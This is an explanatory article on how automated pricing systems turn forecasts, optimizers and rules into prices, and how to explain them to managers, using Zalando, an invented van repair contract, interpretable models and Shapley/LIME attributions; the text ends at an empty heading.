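# Explaining Automated Pricing Decisions to Managers Who Are Not Specialists

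## How an automated price is made and what the manager decides

Automated pricing, or algorithmic pricing, is the use of software to recommend prices or set them. Companies have done this for decades. Durbin and D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Consumer apprehension grows as US retailers adopt AI-assisted pricing tools*, explain that AI now helps such software find patterns in sales and competitors' prices, predict demand, and estimate how a different price would affect sales and profit. They cite a 2025 survey by the consultancy Simon-Kucher in which 28% of more than 2,200 business leaders said they used AI software for "real-time price optimization". Optimizing a price means choosing the one that best advances a business goal, which is often profit, though a firm may also want to attract shoppers or clear a warehouse.

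At the online fashion retailer Zalando, the pricing manager, not the tool, is responsible for the result of automated pricing, according to *Setting optimal prices during a sales event steered by humans* (Gouttes, 2024). Many managers in this position know their trade well but have no training in statistics. They receive a figure they did not calculate and must accept it, change it, or defend it to a customer or a finance director. Anyone who wants to explain the figure to them needs to know how the software produced it.

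### Forecast, optimizer, rules

Most automated pricing has three steps. First, a forecast model, a statistical model based on patterns in past cases, predicts things such as what a customer will cost, how many claims will come in, or how many coats will sell at 20% off. A price optimizer then uses those forecasts to find the price expected to best serve a stated goal. Finally, pricing rules set by people limit the final price, for example by capping how much it can change from one week to the next.

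A strange price can come from any of these three steps. The forecast may be poor, the optimizer may be set up for a goal that the manager does not share, or a rule may have moved the price far from the optimizer's result. Different people are often responsible for the three steps, so a manager who can tell them apart also knows whom to call.

Retailers once did all of this by hand. The clothing chain Zara marked down its unsold stock through a manual and informal process until 2007, when Caro and Gallien began working with its pricing team on a replacement. *Clearance Pricing Optimization for a Fast-Fashion Retailer* (Caro and Gallien, 2011) describes the new system, in which a forecasting model feeds a price optimization model. Zara tested it in a controlled experiment in all its Belgian and Irish stores during the 2008 autumn and winter season.

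Rules became more important as people became less involved in setting prices. *Believing in Analytics*, by Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, describes two cases in which unsupervised software set prices by tracking competitors. In one, the price of a textbook reached $23 million. In the other, thousands of products went on sale at £0.01, and many small vendors lost money, some as much as £100,000. A simple price ceiling or floor would have prevented both errors.

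### Zalando's process

Zalando is a good real case because its staff have described its pricing in unusual detail. The company sells in 29 European markets and prices more than 600,000 products. Decrouez, Huelden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Opportunity Cost with Stock Lifetime Value* that this number requires automation. Zalando buys most of its stock before the season starts and can reorder little of it, so discounts are its main way to avoid being left with unsold stock, such as boots in March.

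Each product starts at full price, and weekly repricing begins after a while. *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) describes how this works. The forecast model produces a grid of predicted weekly demand for every product in every country at 15 possible discount levels, starting from full price.

*Deep Learning based Forecasting* (Kunz, Birr and colleagues, 2023) describes the model behind that grid. The model forecasts demand 26 weeks ahead from inputs such as brand, product category, past sales, past discounts and stock. The forecast already reflects some human judgment. When a shoe sells out in two sizes, recorded sales understate what customers would have bought, so staff estimate the missing demand from the usual split between sizes. They also build the model so that a deeper discount can never lower predicted demand. Both choices are sensible,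 but a manager would not discover them by looking at the price.

The optimizer uses the grid to select a discount between 0% and 70% for each product and country, maximizing expected profit while meeting a revenue target. Other constraints express commercial strategy, and some are safety limits: a maximum discount and a maximum change from week to week. Huelden and colleagues explain that these limits make the software less likely to act on forecasts that are very uncertain or go beyond the data.

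At Zalando the software applies these limits during the optimization, so it searches only among prices that satisfy them. Other firms may apply a limit at the end, adjusting a price that the optimizer has already chosen. That leaves a record of both the proposed price and the final one, which the firm can show a manager. When the limit is applied during the search, only the final price is recorded, and somebody has to run the optimizer again without the limit to learn what it cost the firm.

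Category managers, who each watch one part of the range (men's outdoor sportswear, say), then see the automated price and may propose a different one, called an override. Pricing managers approve or reject these proposals country by country, in batches that can run to thousands of products, and check only whether the overall discount level fits the country's business constraints. In the period that Huelden and colleagues studied, overrides made up about 7% of daily prices and about 15% of revenue. Overrides could only lower a price, and a category manager's discount applied equally in every country. Zalando ran two field experiments to test whether the overrides were worthwhile, and found that it depended heavily on which overrides were used.

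For sales events, which take up about 35% of the year, Zalando built a separate system with daily forecasts. Here managers do something more interesting than correct single prices. Birr, Huelden and colleagues (2026), in *High-Frequency Pricing at Scale for E-Commerce*, write the goal as a sum that the optimizer makes as large as it can for each product:

long-term profit + α × net merchandise value

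Net merchandise value is, roughly, the revenue from the event after returns and sales tax. Managers choose the weight α (alpha). When α is zero, only long-term profit counts. As α rises, the software recommends deeper discounts, which raise immediate revenue but reduce long-term profit. However, α means nothing to most people. Gouttes concedes that nobody can observe it in practice and that managers need a chart showing the financial result the system predicts for each value of α.

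Birr and colleagues call this system decision support under human oversight. *Tricks from the Trade for Large-Scale Markdown Pricing* (2024), also about Zalando, says that nobody can guarantee human oversight with so many products and so little time. The two descriptions are compatible because managers at this scale watch goals, totals and a small share of the products, and nobody reads all 600,000 prices.

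### A van, a probability and a price

A much smaller, invented case shows the arithmetic. A firm sells one-year repair contracts for delivery vans. The customer pays once, and if the van needs a certain major repair during the year, the firm pays for it. The repair costs $2,000. For simplicity, each van needs it at most once.

The forecast model gives one van a 12% chance of needing the repair within the year. This forecast is probabilistic, which means it gives each possible outcome a probability instead of predicting a single outcome. The 12% means that among many vans with the same input data, about 12 in every 100 should need the repair within the year.

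Multiplying the chance by the cost gives the expected cost, 0.12 × $2,000 = $240. The word "expected" misleads people, because this van will cost either nothing or $2,000. The $240 is the average over many such contracts, and the firm must collect this amount on each one to pay for repairs on the few that need them.

Running the contract adds $40 in expenses. The optimizer then adds a margin, the part of the price left over after expected cost and expenses. A larger margin earns more on each contract but sells fewer contracts, and the optimizer sets the margin at $50. The proposed price is therefore $240 + $40 + $50 = $330. But this customer paid $290 last year, and a pricing rule limits increases to 10%. The firm therefore charges $319, the most the rule allows, and the expected margin falls from $50 to $39.

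Suppose the van breaks down in the spring. The firm has taken in $319, spent $40 on expenses and $2,000 on the repair, and lost $1,721. A manager who sees that loss in a report will naturally say that the model was wrong.

The breakdown does not show that the model was wrong. If the firm sells ten of these contracts, each van has a 12% chance of needing the repair, and the vans fail independently, the chance that at least one will need it is about 72%. A firm that treated every loss as a modeling error would find errors every month even if its model were perfect.

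One breakdown is only weak evidence that a 12% forecast was too low. A breakdown would be twice as likely if the true chance were 24%, so it shifts the evidence slightly toward the higher figure, but the next van that gets through the year shifts it part of the way back. A single breakdown could disprove only a forecast of zero. Likewise, one van getting through the year without a breakdown does little to show that the model is right. A firm can test the model on a large group of vans by checking whether about 12 in 100 of those with a 12% forecast break down. Statisticians call this match between forecasts and outcomes "calibration".

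Some pricing systems do not give managers a probability to check. Kunz and colleagues define their prediction target as a full probability distribution of demand, but say that in practice they approximate it with a single number. Birr and colleagues say their sales-event system does not explicitly model demand uncertainty. A manager who receives a single-number forecast of 140 pairs next week cannot tell from it whether sales of 90 would be highly unusual or fairly common. This makes it harder to judge whether a shortfall was bad luck.

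### What "why this price?" can mean

When a manager asks why the price is $319, the question has at least three meanings, and it is easy to answer one the manager didn't intend.

The manager may want to know how the firm calculated the price. Expected repairs of $240, expenses of $40 and a margin of $50 add up to $330, which the 10% rule reduces to $319. A firm with decent records can always give this complete and exact answer, but the answer doesn't show whether the 12% is sound.

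The manager may instead be asking what evidence the price rests on. That mostly means asking which facts about the van went into the 12%, how many similar vans are in the data, and how old those records are. A price can be calculated correctly and still rest on weak evidence. In an example from Gouttes, Zalando never discounts its best-sellers heavily but discounts slow sellers a great deal, so its records contain deep discounts almost only on products that few people wanted. The model will still predict how a best-seller would do at a deep discount, but that prediction is based on slow sellers. One remedy Gouttes lists is a rule forbidding deep discounts on the best products.

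The data can also lack any evidence of a relevant event, such as a rival's aggressive campaign or a football championship that keeps shoppers at home. A manager who knows about the event has private information, which means relevant information that the model lacks. Gouttes gives this as one reason why some human intervention will always be necessary.

The hardest question is whether the price is right. Explaining the calculation can't settle this, because the answer depends on what the firm is trying to achieve. Decrouez and colleagues report that Zalando's trading teams often pursue short-term revenue, which they can see and measure, while its leadership needs credible estimates of long-term profit. Even with the same forecast for the same pair of sneakers, the two groups can reasonably want different discounts, because an early discount raises this week's revenue but uses up stock that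 might have sold later for more.

The van raises the same difficulty on a small scale. The optimizer proposed $330 and the firm charged $319. The $11 difference is a mistake if the only goal is margin on this contract. If the rule exists because customers leave after steep increases, giving up the $11 may be worthwhile, but the firm would need to see many renewals to find out. Even an accurate account of how the price was produced doesn't answer a manager who asks whether the price is right.

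### The manager's part in different trades

How much the manager decides varies widely. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025), an experiment in which participants set prices for a firm, compares two arrangements. In one, the algorithm recommends a price and the participant can override it at any time. In the other, a participant who chooses the algorithm hands over every price decision for the whole period. Most businesses use an arrangement between these two, and the most important detail in practice is what happens when the manager does nothing.

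In retail markdowns like Zalando's, the automated price takes effect unless someone steps in. The manager's job is to choose the few products worth a second look, and an explanation is useful if it helps with that choice.

In many hotels, the software recommends a price and the manager decides whether to use it. Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner (2023), in *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied nine hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside company. The manager sees the recommended price beside the current one and can accept it with a single click, while entering a different price takes another screen and some typing. If the manager does nothing, the old price stays. The recommendation for a given room and date changed about once a week. Managers changed the price about once every 35 days, and when they did, they copied the recommendation exactly in roughly 85%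 of cases. The hotels are mostly small family-run businesses where pricing takes up little of the working week, and Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner attribute much of the delay to the time and attention that a price change takes. An explanation therefore has to give these managers a reason to spend that time and attention. They also mention that some vendors let the software change prices by itself within a range and ask for approval outside it.

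Managers at a large chain may instead look at the recommendation and refuse it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a system for China Lodging Group, a budget chain of about two thousand hotels, where managers would not act on a room allocation they could not explain. The designers simplified the problem until the whole policy fitted in a table that a manager could read. They used steps of ten percentage points for revenue per room and allowed only three discounts (10%, 20% and 30%).

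Insurance is most like the van contract, because the insurer sets its price before it knows what the customer will cost. For mass products such as car insurance, a manager typically works with the rate table and the results for whole groups of customers, and seldom deals with individual quotes. An underwriter pricing one large commercial risk has more freedom to depart from the model's price, and often has information about the client that the model lacks.

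In house buying, the firm pays the price instead of charging it, and if it pays too much, it is left owning the overpriced house. Opendoor, which buys homes to resell them, uses AI to improve its valuations and cut manual steps, according to Inman's *Opendoor Pushes AI Pivot Amid Stock Volatility* (2026). Its former competitor Zillow relied too heavily on automation. Bloomberg Businessweek reported in November 2021 that Zillow at first had local agents price each home to check the algorithm's figure, and had property experts at headquarters vet the offers. The company then cut back both checks to get offers out faster. In early 2021 its forecasts lagged behind a rising market and its offers were too low to win many homes, so that spring it raised all its offers. It bought almost 10,000 homes in the third quarter, began listing homes for less than it had paid, and in November closed the business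 with a write-down of up to $569 million. Current and former employees, competitors and business partners blamed the way Zillow had used its software, not bad data or faulty code.

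## Tracing a price from forecast to final figure

A firm can show a manager how it reached the $319 price of the van contract by listing what each stage added or took away.

| Stage | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 12% chance of a $2,000 repair | $240 |
| Expenses | + $40 | $280 |
| Optimizer | + $50 margin | $330 |
| Pricing rule | − $11 (increases limited to 10%) | $319 |

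The $50 margin is the hardest of these figures to account for, because it is not a cost and nobody chose it directly.

### How the optimizer arrived at $330

To set the margin, the optimizer also needs a forecast of how likely the customer is to buy at each possible price. Suppose it compares three prices. The contract costs the firm $280 on average, so the profit on a sale is the price minus $280. Multiplying that profit by the chance of a sale gives the expected profit per quote, where a quote is any price offered, accepted or not.

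| Price | Profit on a sale | Chance of a sale | Expected profit per quote |
|---|---|---|---|
| $310 | $30 | 50% | $15.00 |
| $330 | $50 | 40% | $20.00 |
| $350 | $70 | 26% | $18.20 |

The optimizer proposes $330 because its expected profit is the highest.

The table also shows how close the choice was. If the chance of a sale at $350 were 29% instead of 26%, $350 would be the better price, and a demand forecast can easily be off by three percentage points. The choice of $330 over $310 is safer. With the chance at $310 unchanged, the chance at $330 would have to fall from 40% to below 30% before $310 became better. A manager who hears that a rival is about to sell the same contract for $300 can see that the chances of a sale are the figures to question.

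Few optimizers come with such a table. Goerigk and Hartisch (2022), in *A Framework for Inherently Interpretable Optimization Models*, point out that an expert who can explain the model behind an optimizer may still struggle to tell a planner why today's plan differs from yesterday's. Comparing two solutions is easy, they add, but the person asking must already have an alternative in mind, which is unlikely in a complex problem such as factory scheduling. This is less of a problem in pricing, because a manager nearly always has another price in mind, such as last year's or a competitor's.

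### When a rule sets the price

The 10% rule then lowers the price to $319. If the chance of a sale falls in a straight line between $310 and $330, it is 45.5% at $319. The expected profit per quote is 0.455 × $39, or about $17.70, so the rule costs the firm about $2.30 a quote.

At the lower price, the firm earns $11 less on each contract it would have sold anyway, but it also attracts more customers. Out of 1,000 quotes, it sells about 455 contracts instead of 400, and its expected profit falls from $20,000 to about $17,700.

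A rule is binding if removing it would change the price. A useful report names the binding rule, gives the price and expected profit with and without it, and explains why the rule exists. For the van, it would state that the limit on increases held the price at $319 instead of $330 and lowers expected profit by about $2.30 a quote this year. It should add that this figure leaves out any customers the firm keeps because of the limit.

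When there are several rules, the firm has to rerun the calculation without each one in turn. Suppose it also had a price ceiling of $325 for small vans. Removing the 10% limit would then raise the price only to $325, and removing the ceiling alone would change nothing. A report that only listed the rules the $330 proposal had broken would mislead the manager about how much each one changed the price.

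The cost of a rule also depends on when the firm applies it. If the firm applied the limit before the optimizer chose among its three prices, instead of afterward, the optimizer would pick $310, the only price allowed, and expected profit would fall to $15. The 10% rule would then cost $5 a quote.

A binding rule can also hide changes in the forecast. With these purchase chances, the optimizer proposes at least $330 whenever the repair forecast is above 9.5%, but the rule keeps the price at $319. If the forecast for the van rises to 14%, expected repairs and expenses come to $320 and the optimizer proposes $350, but the customer still pays $319. The firm is then selling the contract for a dollar less than it expects to pay out, and a manager who watches only final prices sees no change. The report should therefore always show the optimizer's proposal beside the final price.

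Somebody also has to choose the limits. Ikeda, Nishimura and Umetani (2024), in *Interpretable Price Bounds Estimation with Shape Constraints in Price Optimization*, note that staff who set prices may distrust a system that proposes prices far from their past ones. The limits need to be wide enough to keep good opportunities but narrow enough to exclude unrealistic prices. The researchers, who work at the Japanese company Recruit, derive limits from past decisions. For each current profit margin, they look at the margins that staff moved to next and take a range that covers most of them.

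The raw results could be puzzling. In one case the lowest permitted margin was smaller for products now earning 1.0% than for products earning 0.9%. Ikeda and colleagues therefore force the limits to rise steadily with the current margin. They also base the limits on the current margin alone, because limits based on a longer price history would be harder to read. On Recruit's own data, this smoothing also made the estimated limits more accurate. But limits learned from past prices carry over past habits, so if staff were too timid about raising prices, the new limits will keep increases too small.

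### Prices built by multiplication

The van price is a sum, so the firm can assign each dollar to one stage. Many other prices come from multiplying several factors, which makes each factor's dollar contribution less clear.

Miroshnichenko (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing*, describes a system that prices each night in a rental property as follows:

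price = market rate × language-model factor × daily factor

The market rate comes from a group of competing listings. A language model supplies a factor that moves the property's price above or below that rate based on its reviews and location, and this factor changes about once a month. A daily factor, which stays between 0.82 and 1.22, is the product of four adjustments for how full the competitors are, whether the night is the only free one between two bookings, how soon the night is, and, for properties with at least four rooms, how full the property is. A person then accepts, changes or rejects the proposed price.

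In an invented example, a night has a market rate of $200 and a language-model factor of 1.2. The night is a gap between two bookings, so the system applies its default 10% discount. The other adjustments are neutral. The price is $200 × 1.2 × 0.9 = $216, or $16 above the market rate. How much each factor contributes to that difference depends on which one comes first in the explanation.

| Order | Language-model factor | Daily factor | Total |
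|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model factor first | + $40 | − $24 | + $16 |
| Daily factor first | + $36 | − $20 | + $16 |

Both rows are correct. The language-model factor adds 20% in each, which is $40 on a price of $200 but $36 on the already discounted $180. A manager who sees $40 for one property and $36 for another may look for a difference between their reviews when there is none.

The simplest remedy is to show percentages, which stay the same in any order. If managers want dollars, the firm can choose one order, preferably the one the software follows, and use it in every report. It can also average each dollar amount over all possible orders, which gives +$38 and −$22 here. Shapley values, a common way of dividing a forecast among its inputs, are based on this kind of averaging.

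Order can matter much more when a rule is involved. When the van's forecast rises from 12% to 14%, the rise adds $20 to the price if the explanation measures it before applying the 10% limit, and nothing if it applies the limit first.

Managers also need to know what level of competitor occupancy the system treats as neutral. By default, the rental system treats competitors as normally busy when they are 65% full. Fitting the system to one property's history moved that point to 42%. On a night when competitors are half full, the default gives a 3% discount, while the new neutral point, with everything else unchanged, gives a 1.6% premium. The manager would therefore read that demand was weak or strong depending on the setting, even though the market was the same.

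Even a careful breakdown cannot explain what happens within each stage. It can show that the language-model factor added $40, but not why the factor is 1.2 rather than 1.1. The evidence that the system earns more money is also thin, because Miroshnichenko tested it on a single two-room property, using a simulated market fitted to the same data the system had learned from.

### Models built to be readable

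A firm can avoid some of this difficulty by using interpretable models, which are simple enough for a person to follow from input to result. Insurers have long used them. A car insurer's rate table might list a base premium of $300, a multiplier of 1.5 for drivers under 25, and a multiplier of 0.9 for small cars. A driver under 25 with a small car would then pay $405, which anyone can check with a calculator.

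Such tables usually come from a generalized linear model, or GLM. In the form insurers commonly use, the model adds one term for each characteristic to get the logarithm of expected claims. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original numbers, so the result is a table of multipliers, as *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert, 2025) explains. A basic GLM gives every extra year of a driver's age the same effect, although risk tends to fall after youth and rise again in old age. Analysts can work around this by sorting drivers into age groups, but they have to choose the groups themselves.

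An additive model gives each input its own curve and adds up the values from the curves. The explainable boosting machine that Krúpová and colleagues tested builds its curves from many small decision trees. It improves each curve a little in turn and repeats the cycle many times. The finished curves have steps, and a manager can view them on a chart. The model can also include terms for pairs of inputs, such as driver age and engine power, drawn as colored grids. These pair terms make it harder to say what one input does, because the same pattern can often be split between a single curve and a pair term in more than one way. The apparent effect of driver age, for example, may change when the analyst adds a pair that includes it.

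In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) use a small neural network to draw each curve. They argue that nobody needs to understand the networks' parameters as long as the model shows exactly how each input and each pair of inputs affects the result. They also ask for few inputs, smooth curves where the analyst expects smoothness, and effects that run in only one direction where that is common sense. These requirements can remove some detail. In a test on artificial data, the smoothing removed real turns from one of the curves.

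Additive models and GLMs make the forecast readable, but an optimizer may still turn that forecast into a price in ways a manager cannot follow. Other methods make the pricing policy itself readable. In *Model Distillation for Revenue Optimization*, Biggs, Sun and Ettl (2021) start with a complex model that predicts whether a customer will buy at each price. They then build a short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a price. At each step they choose the question that the complex model predicts will raise revenue most.

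One of their trees prices strawberries for eight groups of grocery shoppers. The price is $1.99 for a single man with an income below $125,000 and $2.99 for an older shopper with children and a higher income. A manager can read the whole policy in a minute and see that it charges people differently by age, income and family, which might be a reason to reject it.

Biggs and colleagues warn against the simpler plan of computing the best price for every customer and fitting a tree to those prices, because the tree can match the prices closely on average and still group customers in a way that loses revenue. The researchers also worked with an airline, which has to file its fares as written rules. The complex model used 65 inputs, and the tree for each route used six, including how far ahead the passenger books and whether the trip includes a Saturday night.

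Sun and Ettl later helped develop a successor at IBM, described in *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (Drissi, Ettl and colleagues, 2026). The method builds the firm's pricing rules into the search for the tree, so every candidate tree already satisfies them. A major airline used it to price premium seats in a 17-week trial, and revenue from these upgrades rose by an estimated 6.9% per booking. The airline could not assign prices at random, so the researchers compared the trial markets with a weighted mix of other markets that had behaved similarly before the trial. The result shows that a readable policy can outperform an airline's existing prices, but not how an opaque policy would have done in the same markets.

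Both methods leave something unexplained. The tree shows exactly who pays what, but the reason $1.99 is best for one group is in the complex demand model, which nobody can read.

*Learning to Price* (Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) presents ADEPT, a method that sets a product's price by adding up the prices of its features. ADEPT addresses why one product costs more than another. In an invented phone market, it prices storage at 14.69, a better camera at 17.78 and a better display at 24.30. A phone with the camera and display costs 42.08, and one with the storage and camera costs 32.47. The difference of 9.61 is the price of the display minus the price of the storage.

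ADEPT learns these values by changing them slightly at random and measuring revenue. The method is easy to explain because a better display adds the same amount to the price of every phone, even if buyers of cheap phones would not pay for it. Sethuraman and Lakshminarayanan tested its pricing only in simulated markets. They used real grocery and fashion data only to check whether product features predict the prices that shops already charge.

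### Rudin's argument and the cost of readability

In the best-known case for using such models, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that people should not make important decisions with a black box and a separate explanation of it. A black box is a model that is too complicated for anyone to follow or that its owner keeps secret.

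Part of the argument concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computed. A separate explanation cannot match the model in every case. If it did, people could use it instead of the model. An explanation that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which. It may also reproduce the model's results from different inputs. For example, a pricing model might set higher prices for vans with high mileage, while the explanation attributes the increase to the postcode where those vans are concentrated.

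Rudin also worries about cases where people have information that the model does not use. COMPAS, a commercial system that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, does not take into account how serious the current crime is, and many judges may not know this. Pricing managers face the same problem. Suppose the manager knows that the van will soon move from highway trips to city deliveries. If a rate table has a multiplier for city driving, the manager can check whether the firm has applied it. With a black box, the manager may count the change twice or not at all.

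COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, most forms will contain an error. When a second model explains a black box, staff have two models to check if something goes wrong.

Rudin calls it a myth that simple models must forecast less accurately than complex ones, at least for data in tables with meaningful columns, which most pricing models use. In a project to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the performance of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading its models, spotting errors in the data and correcting them. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports Rudin's later proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects people's lives without proving that no interpretable model is about as accurate.

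A van repair contract has lower stakes than a bail hearing, so the stakes alone do not justify such a strict standard. But the points about private information and troubleshooting apply to any price that a manager has to defend. The faithfulness problem does not affect the pricing trees, because each tree sets the price itself rather than describing some other policy.

Recent evidence on accuracy in insurance is mixed. *Dual evaluation of performance and fairness from machine learning models* (Israni, Daly and colleagues, 2026) compared the GLM with more complex models on two sets of French car insurance policies, one of 678,013 and the other of 64,515. Models that combine many decision trees did better on most measures. One exception was the size of a claim, which they predicted no better than the GLM on the larger set.

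Small differences in accuracy can matter a lot when insurers compete. Israni and colleagues simulated a market in which two insurers quote for every customer and the customer takes the lower price. The insurer with the less accurate model tends to win the customers it has undercharged, which is called adverse selection. In one comparison on the larger dataset, an insurer using a complex model collected about €2.7 million in premiums and one using a GLM collected €2.1 million, though they paid out similar amounts in claims. On the smaller dataset, the ratio of claims to premiums was about the same for both.

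These results are evidence against the GLM, but weaker evidence against readable models in general, because the study did not include the newer additive models. Rudin had already raised this objection, asking whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree method from 1984 with a deep learning model from 2018. Laub and colleagues did include newer readable models, and their own model was the most accurate in most comparisons with both GLMs and black boxes. They generated their artificial data from the effects of single inputs and pairs of inputs, which are exactly what their model can represent, so their results on real insurance data are more persuasive.

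How much a simple pricing policy loses in earnings depends on how complicated customers' buying behavior is. In one simulated market, Biggs and colleagues found that the best possible policy earned 3.49 per customer, the complex model's policy earned 3.39, and trees that sorted customers into only five or six groups earned 3.37. In another market, five of 20 customer characteristics affected purchases, which is too many for a short tree to separate well, and short trees earned an average of 2.14 out of a possible 2.94.

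The clearest estimate in dollars comes from a related problem, choosing which customers should receive a mailing. *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting* (2025) compares a rule with three conditions against a neural network. The rule earned an expected $2.80 a person, which was 23 cents or 7.5% less than the network but 16% more than mailing everyone. The 23-cent gap was too small to distinguish from chance. According to the paper, black-box models are likely to outperform such rules when customers differ more or the firm has more data.

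A firm can make this comparison itself by running a readable model and a complex one on the same past quotes, which neither model was trained on. The gap in expected profit is the cost of readability, before accounting for how managers will use the model. Field evidence suggests that readable models can lead managers to make bad overrides. If the van firm's gap were also 7.5%, a readable model would cost it $1.50 of the $20 it expects to earn on a quote. Its 10% limit on increases already costs it more, at $2.30.

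## Showing which inputs moved the forecast

The price breakdown for the van contract begins with $240 of expected repairs, and a manager may want to know why the repair forecast is so high. If the firm uses a rate table, the manager can find the reasons in its multipliers. If the firm uses a complex model, an analyst can produce an attribution, which takes the difference between the forecast and a baseline, or reference case, and divides it among the inputs that moved the forecast.

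Suppose the model uses only age and mileage. This van is eight years old and has 130,000 miles. An average van in the firm's records is five years old, with 75,000 miles and an expected repair cost of $180. The attribution therefore has to account for the $60 difference between this van's forecast and that $180.

### Dividing $60 between two inputs

The analyst runs the model on all four combinations of this van's figures and the average ones.

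| Age | Mileage | Expected repair cost |
|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | $180 |
| This van's | Average | $205 |
| Average | This van's | $200 |
| This van's | This van's | $240 |

Age alone adds $25 and mileage alone adds $20, which together account for $45 of the $60 increase. The model adds the other $15 only when a van is both old and heavily used, so there is no more reason to credit it to one input than to the other.

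As with the rental prices built by multiplication, the amounts depend on the order. If age comes first, it adds $25 and mileage then adds $35. If mileage comes first, it adds $20 and age then adds $40. Averaging the two orders gives age $32.50 and mileage $27.50, which add up to $60. Each input gets its separate effect plus half of the $15.

These averages are Shapley values. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised them in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. The Shapley value of an input is the average change in the forecast when that input joins the others, taken over every possible order. In symbols, for input i:

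φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out i. The number of inputs is n, the number in S is |S|, and v(S) is the forecast when only the inputs in S take this van's values. The exclamation mark means a factorial, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. The second is what i then adds to the forecast. With two inputs, both shares are one half, so age gets ½ × ($205 − $180) + ½ × ($240 − $200) = $32.50.

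The usual argument for this formula is that it is the only one with all four of the properties that *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) calls efficiency, symmetry, the null player property and linearity. Efficiency means that the amounts add up to the whole difference. Symmetry means that inputs that always have equal effects get equal amounts. The null player property means that an input that never changes the forecast gets nothing. Linearity means that when a forecast is the sum of two others, such as engine repairs and gearbox repairs, an input's amount for the total is the sum of its amounts for the two parts.

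Efficiency appeals to businesses because a finance director can check the addition. But the even split of the $15 follows from the properties, not from any fact about vans, so a manager should read the $32.50 as a fair division of credit rather than a measurement of what age costs.

### Compared with what?

A customer who asks why the price went up wants a comparison with last year, so the baseline should be the customer's van as it was then, rather than an average van. Suppose the van was seven years old last year with 95,000 miles, and the model forecasts $200 from those figures. Updating only the age to this year's raises the forecast to $212, and updating only the mileage raises it to $230. The same averaging gives a different answer from this baseline than from an average van.

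| | Baseline: average van | Baseline: last year's quote |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline forecast | $180 | $200 |
| Age | + $32.50 | + $11 |
| Mileage | + $27.50 | + $29 |
| This year's forecast | $240 | $240 |

Age is the larger reason this van costs more than most vans, but mileage is the main reason it costs more than it did last year. Both explanations are correct, so an explanation is incomplete without a stated baseline.

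If the firm has retrained its model since last year, the analyst should first run last year's figures through the new model. Any difference from the original forecast comes from the change of model, not from the customer's van.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common baselines, including a row of zeros, the average of each input and a sample of past cases. A row of zeros makes little sense here because it describes a brand-new van that has never moved. A sample of past cases is more sensible, but it changes over time. If the firm starts covering older fleets, the amount attributed to age will shrink even though neither this van nor the model has changed.

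### What SHAP and LIME calculate

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes four runs of the model for two inputs but more than a million for twenty, and most models cannot run with an input such as mileage left blank. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proposed SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a set of methods that approximate Shapley values for a model's predictions. Kernel SHAP, the version that works with any model, tries a sample of the combinations of inputs and fits a linear formula to the results, weighted so that its coefficients estimate the Shapley values. Faster versions exist for some kinds of models, such as those built from decision trees.

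The software also has to fill in any missing input. In principle, Lundberg and Lee want the average forecast given what is known, so if the only known input is that the van is eight years old, the software should average over vans of that age. Because this average is hard to estimate for every combination of inputs, they allow the software to treat the inputs as independent and take the missing mileage from any van in the sample, including nearly new ones.

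Statisticians call the ideal version conditional and the shortcut marginal. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two agree only when the inputs are independent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of the widely used software for tree models use the marginal version by default. This version can test the model on very rare vans, such as a one-year-old with 200,000 miles, and can make correlated inputs look more important than they are.

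The conditional version can credit an input that the model never uses. Suppose a model ignores age and uses mileage to forecast $240 for this eight-year-old van, against an average of $180. Vans of that age tend to have high mileage, so their average forecast is $200. Knowing only the age therefore raises the expected forecast from $180 to $200, and the conditional version splits the $60 difference into $10 for age and $50 for mileage. The marginal version gives age nothing and mileage the full $60. An analyst checking which inputs the model uses needs the marginal version, because the conditional version shows how much each fact reveals about the forecast.

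*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes a different method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations). LIME creates many altered copies of one case and gets the model's prediction for each. It then fits a short linear formula to those predictions, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. For the van, the formula might add about $8 for each extra 10,000 miles and about $10 for each extra year. These amounts are slopes for cases close to this van, and they need not add up to $60 or any other particular total. Lundberg and Lee showed that LIME produces Shapley values only with one particular set of weights, which differs from the set chosen in the 2016 paper.

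Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no straight-line formula will fit if the model's predictions curve sharply near the case. LIME can measure how well its formula matches the model's predictions nearby, and an analyst should report that figure with the explanation.

Attributions can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant inputs, as their best example shows. A model that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism was right 94% of the time on test data. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which had nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were about atheism. A repair model that relied on the quote's reference number would be just as worthless for new vans, and an attribution would reveal the problem at once.

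### What would have changed the price

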